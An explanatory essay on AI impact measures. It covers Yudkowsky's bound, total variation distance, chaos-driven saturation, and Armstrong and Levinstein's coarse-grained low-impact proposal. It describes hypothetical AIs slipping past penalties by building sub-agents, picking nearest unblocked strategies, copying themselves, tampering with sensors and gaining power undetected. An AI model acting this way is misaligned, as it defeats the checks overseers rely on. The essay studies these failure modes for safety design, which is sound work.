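# Can a simple measure of an AI's influence bound its impact on everything people care about?

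## The claim and what it would have to achieve

An impact measure is a rule that scores each action or plan available to an AI system by how much it would change the world. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that studies how to get AI systems to do what people intend, took up the idea in the mid-2010s. Nobody knew how to write human values into a machine, but they might not have to, because a system that changes very little can't do much harm, whatever its goal. In *Safe impact measure* (2015), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggested that a suitable rule might exist because one very complicated quantity, the impact on everything people care about, might never exceed a much simpler one, roughly the impact on everything large enough to be worth modelling.

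Suppose someone asks a very capable AI to cure a patient's cancer. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, note that the AI could satisfy this request literally by killing the patient and destroying every cell in her body, including the cancerous ones. So the person adds the condition that the cure must have no important side effects. The effect of this condition depends on what counts as "important".

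Arbital's *Value-laden*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of the mid-2010s, compares two cures, each with the side effect of raising the level of one chemical in the patient's body by 5%. The first raises thyroid-stimulating hormone, and probably nobody minds. The second raises serotonin, which noticeably changes her emotional state, and most people would call that quite important. An AI could know all the biology and predict the change of mood in detail, yet be unable to work out from the biology alone which side effect it ought to avoid.

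Categories like "important side effect" are value-laden, meaning that we can't find their boundaries without knowing in detail what people want. In Arbital's terms, the cure disturbs many variables (X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on), and a variable is important if changing it changes how good the outcome is by human standards. But there are endlessly many ways to rank outcomes, each of which makes different variables important, and we can't identify the human ranking from facts about hormones. "Poison" is value-laden too. People can use data to settle what vodka does to a liver and still disagree about whether vodka is poisonous.

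A present-day language model would sort the hormone pair correctly because it has learned a good deal about human wants from training text full of people saying what matters to them. The example still shows that drawing the boundary requires information about human wants, though that information looks easier to get now than it did in 2015.

*Complexity of value*, an entry that Yudkowsky last edited in 2016, gives several reasons to think the full boundary takes a long description. It starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake: life, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, fairness, freedom, adventure, a good reputation and many more. The items don't seem to reduce to one another. Freedom often makes people happier, but a powerful machine built only to maximize happiness would have no reason to preserve freedom once it could set brains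 directly to maximum bliss. The entry adds that value is fragile, because a nearly complete description can lose nearly all of what matters. For example, a description that omits only the requirement that somebody be conscious to enjoy a good life is worth nothing. It also argues that no clever trick will shorten the description much, since almost no 1,000-byte string has a description even ten bytes shorter. That last argument is weak because it holds for strings picked at random, and human values came out of evolution and culture, which may well have left patterns in them. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2025) argues that values do have a generative structure, so an AI could infer many of them from others it already knows. If so, a learner needs fewer facts than Frankena's list suggests, though it still needs some.

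Value learning means getting an AI to acquire human values in enough detail to act on them. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* treats it as a response to a possible mismatch between what people intend and what they program, and lists open problems in learning values from labelled examples. A case from Arbital illustrates one of these problems. Programmers train an AI on the category "person" with examples of people, rocks, shoes and cats, but never think to include a cryonically suspended brain (one frozen in the hope of later revival). By many natural measures of similarity, the frozen brain is closer to a rock than to a person, so an AI that learned the simplest category fitting its examples might very confidently treat the brain as a rock.

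### The 2015 claim

Yudkowsky's hope was to get safety without first finishing that work. Let V(a) stand for how much a plan *a* changes the things people care about, and M(a) for how much it changes all causal processes worth modelling on a macroscale, "or something along those lines", as he put it. The claim is then that M is an upper bound on V:

M(a) ≥ V(a), for every plan *a* the AI could carry out.

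Anyone who has such an M can choose a limit, reject every plan that scores above it, and know that V stays under the same limit without computing V. This requires a common scale for the two quantities, or some other fixed rule for converting a low M into a guarantee of a low V. In the cancer case, M is simpler than V because it counts the thyroid hormone and the serotonin without having to tell them apart.

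Yudkowsky said only that such a bound may be possible, and he called the measure an open problem. He had two reasons for optimism. First, a category that includes everything people care about and many other things can be simpler than one that includes exactly what they care about. Second, aliens with quite different minds, working on the same problem, might plausibly arrive at a measure that humans would also consider safe.

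M has no value until someone specifies what the change is measured against. The usual baseline is the outcome of a null action, in which the AI does nothing. *Low impact*, a companion entry by Yudkowsky, makes the penalty on a plan proportional to the expected distance between its outcome and the outcome of the null action. Armstrong and Levinstein compare the world with one in which the AI was never turned on. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, find a problem with each option. If the baseline is the world as it was when the AI started, the AI has a reason to undo changes that other people make. If it is the world in which the AI never acted, the AI has a reason to reverse any large effect it has had, even one that people have come to rely on. If it is the world in which the AI stops acting from now on, the baseline for a self-driving car halfway round a bend is a crash.

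### Safe, value-agnostic, useful

Under Yudkowsky's definition, a safe impact measure must capture changes to every variable a human might care about, with no odd cases in which a "low impact" action destroys a lot of value. It must also not score so many harmless actions as high impact that no strategy counts as low impact. Together with the reason for wanting such a measure, this definition gives three requirements. The measure must be *safe* (no catastrophe scores low), *value-agnostic* (its designers can state it without information about human values) and *useful* (many worthwhile actions still score low).

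Any two of the three requirements are easy to meet together. A rule that gives every action the maximum score is safe and value-agnostic, but it isn't useful, because an AI limited to low-scoring actions could never do anything. A rule that gives every action a score of zero is value-agnostic and allows every worthwhile action, but it isn't safe, because it also allows every catastrophic one. A safe and useful measure would be V itself, the exact amount by which an action changes what people care about, with an allowance for the changes they asked for. But building it requires solving value learning first, which would remove most of the reason for having an impact measure. Critics doubt that any measure can meet all three requirements.

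False alarms can reduce safety. Some designs have the AI report its larger expected effects to human overseers instead of simply avoiding them. In the discussion of *Low impact*, Yudkowsky imagines ten such overseers, each able to do 4 detailed checks and 40 quick ones a day before getting sloppy, for a total of 440 checks a day. If false alarms push the catastrophic step down to 1,000th on the list, nobody looks at it.

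The inequality also creates a problem for usefulness, because V counts every change to things people care about, including the good ones. Curing a disease matters enormously to people, so any M that bounds V must give the cure a high score too. This hardly matters for a small favour, but for anything larger the measure needs what Yudkowsky calls a "hole", a permitted effect that doesn't count. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of research problems in machine learning, similarly says that people really want to avoid harm to others, and that there is no need to prevent a side effect everyone likes. Armstrong and Levinstein are fairly relaxed about this because they think people can usually describe the benefit they want much more clearly than all the harms they fear. That seems right for the benefit itself, but it is less obvious for everything the benefit goes on to cause.

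### What the measure was for

The first intended use was a low-impact agent, which carries out a limited task while disturbing as little else as possible. The standard example in *Low impact* is an order to paint all cars pink. An agent might do this with self-replicating nanomachines that keep replicating after the last car is painted, and a working impact measure would rate that plan much worse than one using ordinary paint. Naiff and Goel use a harder task, also from Yudkowsky, which is to place two strawberries, identical down to the cellular level, on a plate and do nothing else. Making the strawberries would take powers far beyond current technology, and the measure is meant to keep the agent from using them to do anything else.

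Armstrong and Levinstein write the goal of such an agent as

U = u − μR,

where u scores the task, R is the impact penalty and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They want u to have a ceiling that the agent can get close to without much difficulty. Otherwise a big enough gain on the task could pay for any amount of impact. The formula also shows that the rule giving every action the maximum score is worse than useless as a penalty. If R is the same for every plan, subtracting it changes nothing about which plan comes out on top, and the agent behaves as if it had no impact penalty.

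The second use was an Oracle, a system that only answers questions and should affect the world outside its box only through its answers. Yudkowsky describes a proposal by Stuart Armstrong in which the box has a single output channel. A quantum event almost always links the channel to the Oracle, but with a small probability links it to a source of random noise. The Oracle's impact is then the difference between the world in which it sent its message and the world in which the noise happened to produce the same message. The message's own effects are the same in both worlds, so they cancel out. A radio signal that the Oracle smuggled out of the box would not cancel, so it counts. But an answer that persuaded its readers to do something disastrous would add nothing to the measured impact.

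The third was safe shutdown, which is harder to ask for than it sounds. An AI whose only goal is to be off might do best by building another machine that takes over all available matter, so that nobody can switch the first one back on. An impact measure would rule this out. It would also allow what *Low impact* calls abortable plans, which the operators can stop halfway with little lasting effect, for instance because each of the pink nanomachines carries a self-destruct switch.

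Researchers disagreed from the start about how much effort all this would save. In the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, Yudkowsky thought it more likely than not that an AI which acts on its own full understanding of human values is a lot harder to build than one which keeps its impact low and reports the large effects it expects. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was sceptical. He replied that an AI needs to predict its users about as well to carry out instructions at all as it does to predict what they would call harm.

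### Holding up under search

An impact measure for a weak system only has to cover what that system is likely to do. A measure for a capable planner has to cover more, because the planner searches many plans for the one that scores best, and plans whose impact the measure misses will score well.

*Edge instantiation*, another entry from the same collection, gives an example based on the Sorcerer's Apprentice. An agent is told to fill a cauldron, and its programmers, worried about a flood, forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material in total. The agent moves less than 50 kilograms while building a second agent, which builds more agents, and they flood the workshop. Measuring impact by the mass a machine moves requires no information about human values, and a limit on that mass still allows plenty of useful work. The limit also bounds the damage from a machine that can only carry buckets,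 but not from one that can build other machines.

Patching that gap tends to lead to the next one. *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a penalty rules out the best plan, the next best is often a similar plan that barely avoids the penalty. Companies do something similar when a profitable practice becomes illegal and they switch to a barely legal version of it. A designer could check all nine squares in noughts and crosses and be sure that no loophole remained, but nobody can list every similar plan in molecular biology or in the world at large. Giving the agent a modest target doesn't obviously help either. *Edge instantiation* considers an agent that gets full marks for any cauldron holding at least four buckets of water, and no extra credit for more. It can still raise its chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99% by making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in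 case one breaks down.

Testing gives limited assurance, because an AI with few options may behave as its designers intended throughout its trials and find a gap in the measure only later, when it has learned more or can do more. Yudkowsky therefore proposed the Omni Test as an ideal standard. Even if the AI suddenly had perfect control over every particle in the universe, the measure should assign a high impact score to any plan that people would intuitively say has a large influence on the future. Nobody expects an AI to get such powers, but *Omni test* treats a failure in that case as a flaw in the present design. It compares this to rocket software that would crash if four planets lined up, which is a bug today even if the planets may not line up for a century. The inequality must therefore hold for plans that no human has thought of, and only a general argument about M could show that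 it does.

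## Why a bound can be simple, and why the simplest bounds fail

M might be simple because describing all side effects may take fewer words than describing only the ones people mind. Arbital's entry on value-laden categories supposes that an AI already has a rich vocabulary for facts, including words for thyroids and serotonin. Its programmers could use that vocabulary to send it a message marking off the side effects that people mind. The message would have to be long, because the boundary is "squiggly" and each of its turns, such as the one between thyroid hormones and serotonin, needs its own words. A boundary around all side effects has fewer turns, so a short message might be enough.

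The entry compares this to a library of every possible book, which contains less information than a library of one book. Information here is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that prints the library. A few lines of code can print every string of a million characters in alphabetical order, including every possible novel of that length. A program that prints only one particular novel has to contain that novel, perhaps compressed to a few hundred thousand bytes.

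The complete library is simple to describe, but nobody can look anything up in it. With an alphabet of 30 characters, it holds 30^1,000,000 volumes, so a shelf number that picks out one of them is about as long as the book. A larger category also isn't always simpler. A library of every book except the ones a certain reader would enjoy is enormous, but describing it takes a full account of that reader's taste. So the argument shows that some simple category contains everything people care about, but it leaves open whether a simple category can do that without also containing nearly everything else.

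Arbital's entry applies the same idea to simulating a human brain. A brain is almost certainly chaotic, so no simulation will reproduce exactly what the original would have done, and programmers need one that is good enough. But what counts as "good enough" depends on what people value, since they would object to a simulation that developed psychosis and wouldn't notice countless other differences. The programmers could instead choose a broad set of brain properties and require the simulation to leave the expected value of each one unchanged. Including properties that nobody cares about does no harm, as long as it is still possible to build a simulation that passes.

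### A bound that holds for every utility function

For one very broad measure, there is a short proof that it bounds everything anyone could care about. Call a rule that gives each possible outcome a number for how good it is a utility function, and suppose the numbers run from 0 to 1. Let P(o) be the probability of outcome *o* if the AI carries out an action, and Q(o) its probability under the null action. The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, where an event is any set of outcomes. Then, for every such utility function U,

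|E_P[U] − E_Q[U]| ≤ TV(P, Q),

where E_P[U] is the expected utility of acting and E_Q[U] that of doing nothing.

To prove it, write the gain in expected utility as a sum over outcomes:

E_P[U] − E_Q[U] = Σ U(o) × [P(o) − Q(o)].

Let A be the set of outcomes that the action makes at least as likely as the null action does. Outside A, P(o) − Q(o) is negative, so dropping those terms can't lower the sum. Replacing each remaining U(o) with 1 can't lower it either, because no utility is above 1. The sum is then P(A) − Q(A), the difference in probability for one event, which can't exceed the largest such difference for any event. If the action lowers expected utility, the same argument works with P and Q swapped. HDS's *Exercise 3.13* (2020), from an online collection of worked problems in high-dimensional statistics, gives the same proof for continuous outcomes.

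Some utility function always reaches the bound. If every outcome in A has a utility of 1 and every other outcome has a utility of 0, the gain is exactly P(A) − Q(A). No event has a larger difference, because adding outcomes to A or removing them can't increase it. So no smaller bound can hold for every utility function on this scale.

Take a patient with an infection and four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Null action | Action | Difference |
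|---|---|---|---|
| Full recovery | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.02 |
| Partial recovery | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| No improvement | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |
| Death | 0.02 | 0.04 | +0.02 |

The probability of death differs the most, by 0.02, so the distance is 0.02. Someone who rates the outcomes 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 gets an expected utility of 0.864 from doing nothing and 0.844 from the action, a loss of 0.02. Someone who rates full recovery at 0.9 and death at 0.4 loses only 0.01, and a machine that cares only about paperclips loses nothing. If the columns were swapped, so that the action halved the patient's risk of death, the distance would still be 0.02.

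The theorem assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. If the gap between the best and worst utilities is R, the bound becomes R × TV(P, Q). If someone rates full recovery at 1 and death at −999, the gap is 1,000 and the bound is 20, and the action lowers this person's expected utility by exactly 20. If utilities are unbounded, the theorem gives no finite bound. Rescaling everything to between 0 and 1 doesn't remove the problem. When the worst outcome is human extinction, a limit of 0.02 on the distance permits an action that adds two percentage points to the chance of extinction. Most people would want a limit many thousands of times lower, and choosing it means deciding how bad the worst outcome is compared with the losses they would accept.

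Still, this is the kind of M that Yudkowsky hoped for. Its designers need to know how likely each outcome is, but apart from the scale, they don't need to know what anyone wants. It also applies separately to every quantity that people care about, once each has its own scale from 0 to 1, so a gain in one can't hide a loss in another. The remaining question is whether it separates dangerous actions from harmless ones.

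Total variation distance over full descriptions of the outcome measures how probable it is that the AI changes something, but people who worry about impact also want to know how much changes. Suppose the AI switches on a yellow lamp that would otherwise have stayed off. The probability that the lamp is on goes from 0 to 1, so the distance is 1, the maximum. Launching a nuclear missile also scores 1. The theorem is still correct here, since a utility function may depend only on whether that lamp shines yellow. But an AI under a strict limit on total variation distance could do nothing that reliably made a visible difference.

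### Counting particles

One way to measure how much changes is to count the particles that an action affects. A lamp affects a few and a war affects a great many. Yudkowsky rejected this measure using a calculation about the Moon. Newton's law gives the acceleration of the Moon toward a mass *m* on Earth as

a = Gm/d².

With G = 6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ in standard units, a mass of one gram (0.001 kg) and an average distance of 3.84 × 10⁸ metres, this comes to about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, in line with his rough figure of 4 × 10⁻³¹. If that pull acted alone on a Moon at rest, it would move the Moon less than a seventh of the width of a proton in a year. The gram already pulls on the Moon before an AI picks it up, and lifting it a metre toward the Moon changes that pull by only about one part in 200 million.

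A yes-or-no count ignores all these small numbers. An action changes the gravitational pull on every particle in the Moon a little over a second later, when the change arrives at the speed of light, so all those particles count as affected. The same goes for the Sun after eight minutes, and eventually for distant galaxies. Every action, from sneezing to releasing a plague, therefore gets the same score, which is the number of particles that anything leaving here at light speed can ever reach.

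### Adding up the shifts

The obvious repair is to measure how far each particle moves. The score is then the expected sum, over all particles, of the distance between where each one ends up after the action and where it would have been after the null action. The Moon now contributes very little at first. Yudkowsky objects that the universe contains chaotic processes, in which tiny differences grow large.

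In a gas this happens almost at once. If a molecule hits its neighbour slightly off its original line, it leaves at a slightly different angle, and the error widens until the next collision. In ordinary air a molecule travels about 70 nanometres between collisions and has a radius of about 0.2 nanometres, so each collision multiplies the error by something like 70/0.2, or 350. After 60 collisions the error has grown more than 10¹⁵⁰-fold. This explains how the gravity of a single electron at the edge of the universe is enough to make the paths of air molecules completely different after about 60 collisions. That figure comes from a teaching note by Hammett, of the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, who took it from an exercise in an astrophysics textbook. An air molecule collides several billion times a second, so 60 collisions take around a hundred-millionth of a second.

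These changes could in principle have stayed down among the molecules, but the atmosphere carries them up to the scale of the weather. The textbook formula for a small disturbance δ₀ in a chaotic system is

δ(t) ≈ δ₀ exp(λt),

where λ is the growth rate. Valadão, Aurell and colleagues (2026), in *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence*, explain that in a turbulent fluid λ is roughly √Re/T₀. Here T₀ is the time that the largest eddies take to turn over, and Re, the Reynolds number, measures how strongly the flow's motion dominates its friction. For a wind of 10 metres per second and eddies a kilometre across, T₀ is 100 seconds and Re is about 10⁹, so a sufficiently small disturbance doubles about every two thousandths of a second.

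That rate holds only while the disturbance is weaker than the smallest eddies, which are less than a millimetre across. Bigger structures amplify errors more slowly. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz found a doubling time of a few minutes for structures the size of thunderstorms, according to *Using analogues to investigate error growth and predictability in turbulence* (2026). One might expect the slowdown to protect the large-scale weather for as long as anyone likes, provided that the first disturbance is small enough, but an argument that Valadão and colleagues credit to the meteorologist Douglas Lilly shows otherwise. An error in eddies of one size takes about one turnover time to spoil eddies twice as wide. Each halving of size multiplies the turnover time by 2^(−2/3), or about 0.63. Adding up the delays from the tiniest eddies to the largest gives

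T₀ × (1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + 0.25 + ...) ≈ 2.7 T₀,

and this total stays finite however small the eddies in which the error began.

Simulations of the real atmosphere put the limit of weather prediction at a few weeks. Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), ran a leading forecast model ten times from starting conditions that differed by only a tenth of the present uncertainty in weather observations. After 15 days, each forecast was nearly indistinguishable from weather drawn at random for that time of year. One run, started on 24 December 2015, predicted extreme cold over most of the United States and slightly mild weather in northern Europe, but northern Europe had a severe cold spell. Judt (2018), in *Insights into atmospheric predictability through global convection-permitting model simulations*, used a global model with a 4-kilometre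 grid and estimated a limit of two to three weeks.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) argues for a longer limit, based on experiments with GraphCast, a forecasting model trained on past weather. Yet even in GraphCast, the difference between two nearly identical forecasts doubles about once a day. A disturbance a billion times too small to matter would therefore matter after 30 doublings, or about a month. For an impact measure, a limit of a month is little different from a limit of two weeks.

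A more serious objection is that friction might wipe out a disturbance as small as a butterfly's. Even if it wipes out a sneeze's puff of air, the sneeze can still change the weather through thermal noise, the random jostling of the molecules. Valadão and colleagues disturbed a simplified model of turbulence at a scale below its smallest eddies and averaged the results over a thousand runs. Friction shrank the disturbance, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, before it grew. In a real fluid it might shrink until nobody could tell it from thermal noise. But Hammett's figure implies that the sneeze has already changed the molecules' motion, and therefore the noise. When Valadão and colleagues ran two copies of their model from the same starting point with different thermal noise, the copies still diverged, and the difference went on to grow at the usual rates.

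The expected total stops rising once the air has mixed around the globe. A given molecule's positions in the worlds with and without the sneeze are then like two points picked at random on the Earth's surface, which are 10,000 kilometres apart on average. The atmosphere holds about 10⁴⁴ molecules, so the sneeze's total is about 10⁵¹ molecule-metres. All living human bodies together contain about 6 × 10³⁷ atoms. A catastrophe that moved every one of them 10,000 kilometres would add about 6 × 10⁴⁴ atom-metres, which is less than a millionth of the sneeze's total.

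### Does chaos change the probabilities?

The shift measure follows each particle through two versions of one world. Comparing probabilities gives a different result, as Armstrong noticed in an earlier post, *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012). Suppose one hurricane will strike next season, and it is equally likely to hit any of 100 stretches of coast. Each stretch has a 1% chance. If someone sneezes today, each stretch still has a 1% chance, since nobody can tell where the sneeze will send the storm. The difference between the two probabilities is therefore zero for every stretch. But the sneeze has about a 99% chance of moving the hurricane to a different stretch. Armstrong wanted to compare the probabilities, and warned that chaos makes it hard to estimate the difference directly.

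Total variation distance belongs with the first calculation. Outcomes from the two distributions can be paired in any way that keeps all the probabilities right. The lecture notes *Total Variation Distance* prove that the distance equals the smallest chance, over all such pairings, that the paired outcomes differ. For the hurricane, the best pairing matches each stretch of coast with itself, so the outcomes never differ and the distance is zero. The shift measure has to use the pairing fixed by physics, which matches outcomes in the same world with and without the sneeze, and those outcomes nearly always differ.

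Chaos can't increase total variation distance. If the same physical laws carry both distributions forward, the probability of any event tomorrow equals the probability today of the states that lead to it, so any difference between the distributions tomorrow already exists today. The lamp's score of 1 therefore comes from the lamp itself. Armstrong ran into the general form of this problem. Worlds with an active AI and worlds without one hardly overlap, so comparing them directly gives a distance at or near the maximum whatever the AI does. He suggested grouping similar worlds together, which is a form of coarse-graining.

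Under his post, Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much trouble chaos would still cause. Yudkowsky argued that physics is too unstable for any box to contain an AI's influence, since even the switching of its transistors has effects that grow as they spread. Christiano replied that these effects are real but leave the probabilities almost unchanged. He imagined a hurricane that depends on many yes-or-no events and occurs when an odd number of them come out "yes". Flipping one event always changes whether the hurricane occurs. But if a forecaster is 99% sure about each of 1,000 other independent events, flipping that one event changes the forecaster's probability of a hurricane by 0.98 to the power of 1,000, which is less than two in a billion.

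A commenter called wedrifid objected that such a probability reflects only the forecaster's ignorance, and that in the actual world the sneeze either causes the hurricane or prevents it. That is true, but a forecaster could exploit it only with nearly perfect knowledge of nearly all the other events, and Christiano reasonably called this an outlandish case. In wedrifid's second, better example, an Oracle answers "yes" when asked whether a certain program halts. The answer amounts to the proof of a theorem, which leads to new applied physics and then to a new source of energy with predictable effects on society. A capable predictor could foresee every step, and random weather would not make the result harder to predict.

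I think Christiano is right about the mathematics of random noise, and wedrifid is right that not every long chain of consequences is noise. But in the second example, a new source of energy would be a very large effect that a working impact measure should register, so it isn't a false alarm.

### When every action scores the maximum

A measure saturates when every available action gets the maximum score or very close to it. Particle counts saturate because of physics, the shift measure saturates within weeks or months, and total variation over complete descriptions of the world saturates as soon as the AI does anything noticeable. All three remain upper bounds on the AI's impact on what people care about, but as penalties they work no better than the rule that gives every action the maximum score.

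Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, U = u − μR, subtracts an impact penalty R, weighted by μ, from the task score u. Suppose a careful plan scores 0.90 on the task, a reckless plan scores 0.99, and R is 1 for both. Doing nothing scores zero on the task and has no penalty. If μ is 0.5, the careful plan gets 0.40 and the reckless plan 0.49, so the agent chooses the reckless plan. If μ is 2, both plans come out below zero and the agent does nothing. No value of μ makes the agent choose the careful plan, because both plans have the same penalty and the reckless one scores higher on the task.

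A very slight difference in R doesn't help. If the careful plan's penalty is lower by one part in a million, the careful plan outscores the reckless one only when μ exceeds 90,000, and at that level doing nothing scores higher than both.

Even an agent that always chooses the null action may not be harmless. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky pointed out that a computer officially doing nothing still gives off radiation and updates its display at one moment or another. The agent can use whatever the definition of "nothing" leaves open to pursue its other goals without being penalized.

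### How a better world model can remove the safeguard

Saturation depends on what the agent knows. Yudkowsky worried specifically about the score a measure would give "inside the mind of a superintelligence". A weaker system using the same measure might get sensible scores.

Suppose a workshop robot's model of the world contains 50 objects and a few simple links between them. It predicts that carrying a bucket will affect 3 objects and flooding the room will affect 40. A penalty on the number of affected objects works well, and the robot passes every test its makers give it. Later it learns more physics. It now predicts that any movement it makes will shift the air, which touches everything, and so leave all 50 objects in slightly different states. Carrying the bucket and flooding the room both score 50, so the penalty, though unchanged, no longer affects the robot's choices. If this happens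 only after the system has become very capable, its makers may find out too late to switch it off.

In real weather forecasting, a model's level of detail can determine whether small disturbances appear to matter. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, tested Pangu-Weather, a set of four neural networks that step the weather forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. They ran each network from almost identical starting conditions and tracked how the forecasts diverged. The smallest disturbances grew slowly in the 24-hour network. In the 1-hour network they grew fast, first at small scales and then at larger ones, much as they do in physics-based models. An agent that used the 24-hour network to estimate its effect on the weather would conclude that a disturbance as small as a sneeze has almost no effect for days.

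They traced the difference to the training data, using a much simpler artificial system in which they could control what each network was trained on. Networks trained on only the large, slow variables failed to reproduce the rapid growth. Networks with the same design that were trained on all the variables at every time step roughly reproduced it. This also weakens the case that GraphCast shows a longer limit on weather prediction, because GraphCast was trained on similarly coarse data.

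The parallel with the robot is imperfect, because the more detailed networks made worse forecasts. Pangu-Weather's useful range fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour one. An AI that developers train only to predict large-scale events might therefore keep a coarse model even as it gets more capable, and its impact penalty might continue to work. But that would be luck, since the penalty's definition doesn't require a coarse model. The system might also represent chaos in one part of its reasoning and leave it out of the part that computes the penalty. When Valadão and colleagues asked a couple of chatbots to explain the butterfly effect in simple terms, the answers were imprecise but got the core idea right.

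## Measuring influence on large-scale variables

The natural answer to saturation is coarse-graining, which means describing the world only by large-scale variables such as populations, average temperatures and each country's electricity use. Switching on a lamp gets the maximum total variation distance because a full description of the world includes the lamp. It would hardly change a coarse-grained description, but a nuclear war would change that description a great deal.

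Suppose the designers have chosen their variables, and let f(o) stand for the values those variables take in outcome *o*. Outcomes with the same values form one cell. The action gives each cell a probability, and so does the null action. Call these two distributions over cells P_f and Q_f. Then

TV(P_f, Q_f) ≤ TV(P, Q),

because every set of cells is also a set of outcomes, so the right-hand side already takes every difference on the left into account. If everything people care about is a function of the chosen variables, this smaller distance is still a valid upper bound. The earlier proof works unchanged, with cells in place of outcomes.

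Using large-scale variables can make the measure much more useful. Suppose the AI's forecast of a country's electricity demand for the next hour is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100 megawatts. A 10-watt lamp shifts that curve by a ten-millionth of a standard deviation, which gives a distance of about 4 × 10⁻⁸. A blackout that removed 1,000 megawatts would give a distance of almost exactly 1.

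The "if" carries the whole argument, though. Nothing in the mathematics makes human values depend only on the variables on somebody's list. Where they depend on something else, the bound weakens by a definite amount. Let *w* be the largest difference in utility between any two outcomes in the same cell. Then

|E_P[U] − E_Q[U]| ≤ TV(P_f, Q_f) + w.

To see why, give every outcome in a cell the utility halfway between the best and the worst in that cell. No outcome's utility changes by more than *w*/2, so neither expectation does. If the list covers population and electricity use but not whether anybody is conscious, one cell could hold both a thriving world and a world of unconscious bodies behaving in the same way. Then *w* is close to 1 and the inequality gives no useful bound. Adding variables shrinks *w* but also raises the distance back toward its microscopic value. Coarse-graining works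 only if some list is long enough to make *w* small and short enough to keep the distance small.

### Twenty billion questions

Armstrong and Levinstein try to write such a list. In their notation, X is the event that the AI comes on, and ¬X, their baseline, is the event that it never does. They send the "on" signal down a wire through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it, which makes ¬X a real possibility. They also put the AI in a sealed box to hide whether it is running, rather than to contain it, so that people's reactions to its mere existence don't count as its impact. Armstrong's *The mathematics of reduced impact* (2012) already had a version of this comparison with inaction, in which a random event sometimes erases the AI's source code, though Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher who later designed impact measures of her own, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that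 she thought Armstrong and Levinstein's paper introduced it.

The questions are deliberately miscellaneous. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest the air pressure in Dhaka, the night-time brightness of the South Pole, the rotation speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, along with millions or billions more. Each combination of answers is a cell, and there would be more cells than particles in the reachable universe. The AI's own electricity use has to stay off the list because it would reveal X directly. The definitions can be sloppy. "The stock exchange" might just mean the signal on a certain wire. If a world has no stock exchange, the wire carries something else, which can still be used to compare that world with and without the AI.

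Armstrong and Levinstein argue that an AI couldn't gain great power without disturbing some of the variables. This is easier to believe than the claim that the variables determine everything people value, which they don't rely on. Nobody thinks, for example, that human happiness is a function of the air pressure in Dhaka. But their argument rests on a guess about what a machine much smarter than its designers could do, and no theorem supports it. The 2012 post concedes that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos while barely changing any country's GDP or the number of funny cat pictures viewed each minute. Armstrong and Levinstein also admit that an AI already in control of the world could set every variable to whatever value it liked, so the measure has to detect the AI's influence before then.

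Commenters on that post weren't reassured by the number of questions. One pointed out that a program's variable for iron in the atmosphere is really linked to a sensor, which the AI could tamper with. Another quoted the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare, who distinguished designs so simple that they obviously have no deficiencies from designs so complicated that they have no obvious ones. Armstrong answered that thousands of constraints are easy to write, and that an AI with a capped task score has little to gain by evading them. That helps if evading them has some downside for the AI. But if a plan disturbs none of the variables, its penalty is zero, and even a tiny gain is enough to make the AI choose it.

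Their formula for the penalty has a separate fault. They propose

R = max |P(cell | X) − P(cell | ¬X)|,

where the maximum runs over single cells. Total variation distance takes the maximum over *sets* of cells, and the difference matters. Suppose 100 of the answers behave like independent coin flips whatever the AI does, and one more answer records whether humanity is alive. An AI that is certain to kill everyone changes that answer from yes to no, and the total variation distance is 1. But the coin flips spread each future over 2¹⁰⁰ cells, so no single cell's probability changes by more than 2⁻¹⁰⁰, and R is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. Adding noisy questions makes the catastrophe score lower, which is the opposite of what they were for.

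This is easy to repair by adding up the differences over all cells, as the 2012 post does, which gives exactly twice the total variation distance. Armstrong and Levinstein also say that softer versions of their maximum could work. With the sum, a single disturbed variable raises the score however many others stay the same. Armstrong wanted this property, and in the comments he made fun of a guard who reports that no camera shows an intruder, except camera 5, which is broken. The repair doesn't deal with small chances of disaster, because a penalty based on how much two distributions overlap can be low when there is a small probability of a huge impact, as a commenter noted on his follow-up post, *Domesticating reduced impact AIs*.

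### Other ways to compare the two futures

Armstrong and Levinstein also suggest measuring how important it is to know that the AI was turned on. Given a large set of utility functions and a large set of other facts, they define R as the biggest change that X makes to the expected value of any of those functions, given any selection of those facts. With no extra facts and every utility function from 0 to 1 in the set, R is again the total variation distance, because some utility function always reaches that bound. A smaller set of utility functions gives lower scores, and the bound still holds for human values if they are in the set. One suggestion is to have a superintelligence pick functions that humans might plausibly have, which makes the measure depend on information about values.

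But if the extra facts include the exact state of the atmosphere, a puff of air from the AI's cooling fan determines whether a hurricane forms next month, and the butterfly effect raises the score back to its maximum.

Another of their proposals equates low impact with being undetectable. A person who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no surviving trace probably had very little impact. In the proposed test, an ideal reasoner receives random samples of data about the world 50 years from now and tries to tell whether the AI was ever turned on. R is the fraction of all the data that the reasoner needs before one answer makes the data more than ten times as probable as the other. R is large when the AI did little, so a designer would have to reverse it before using it as a penalty.

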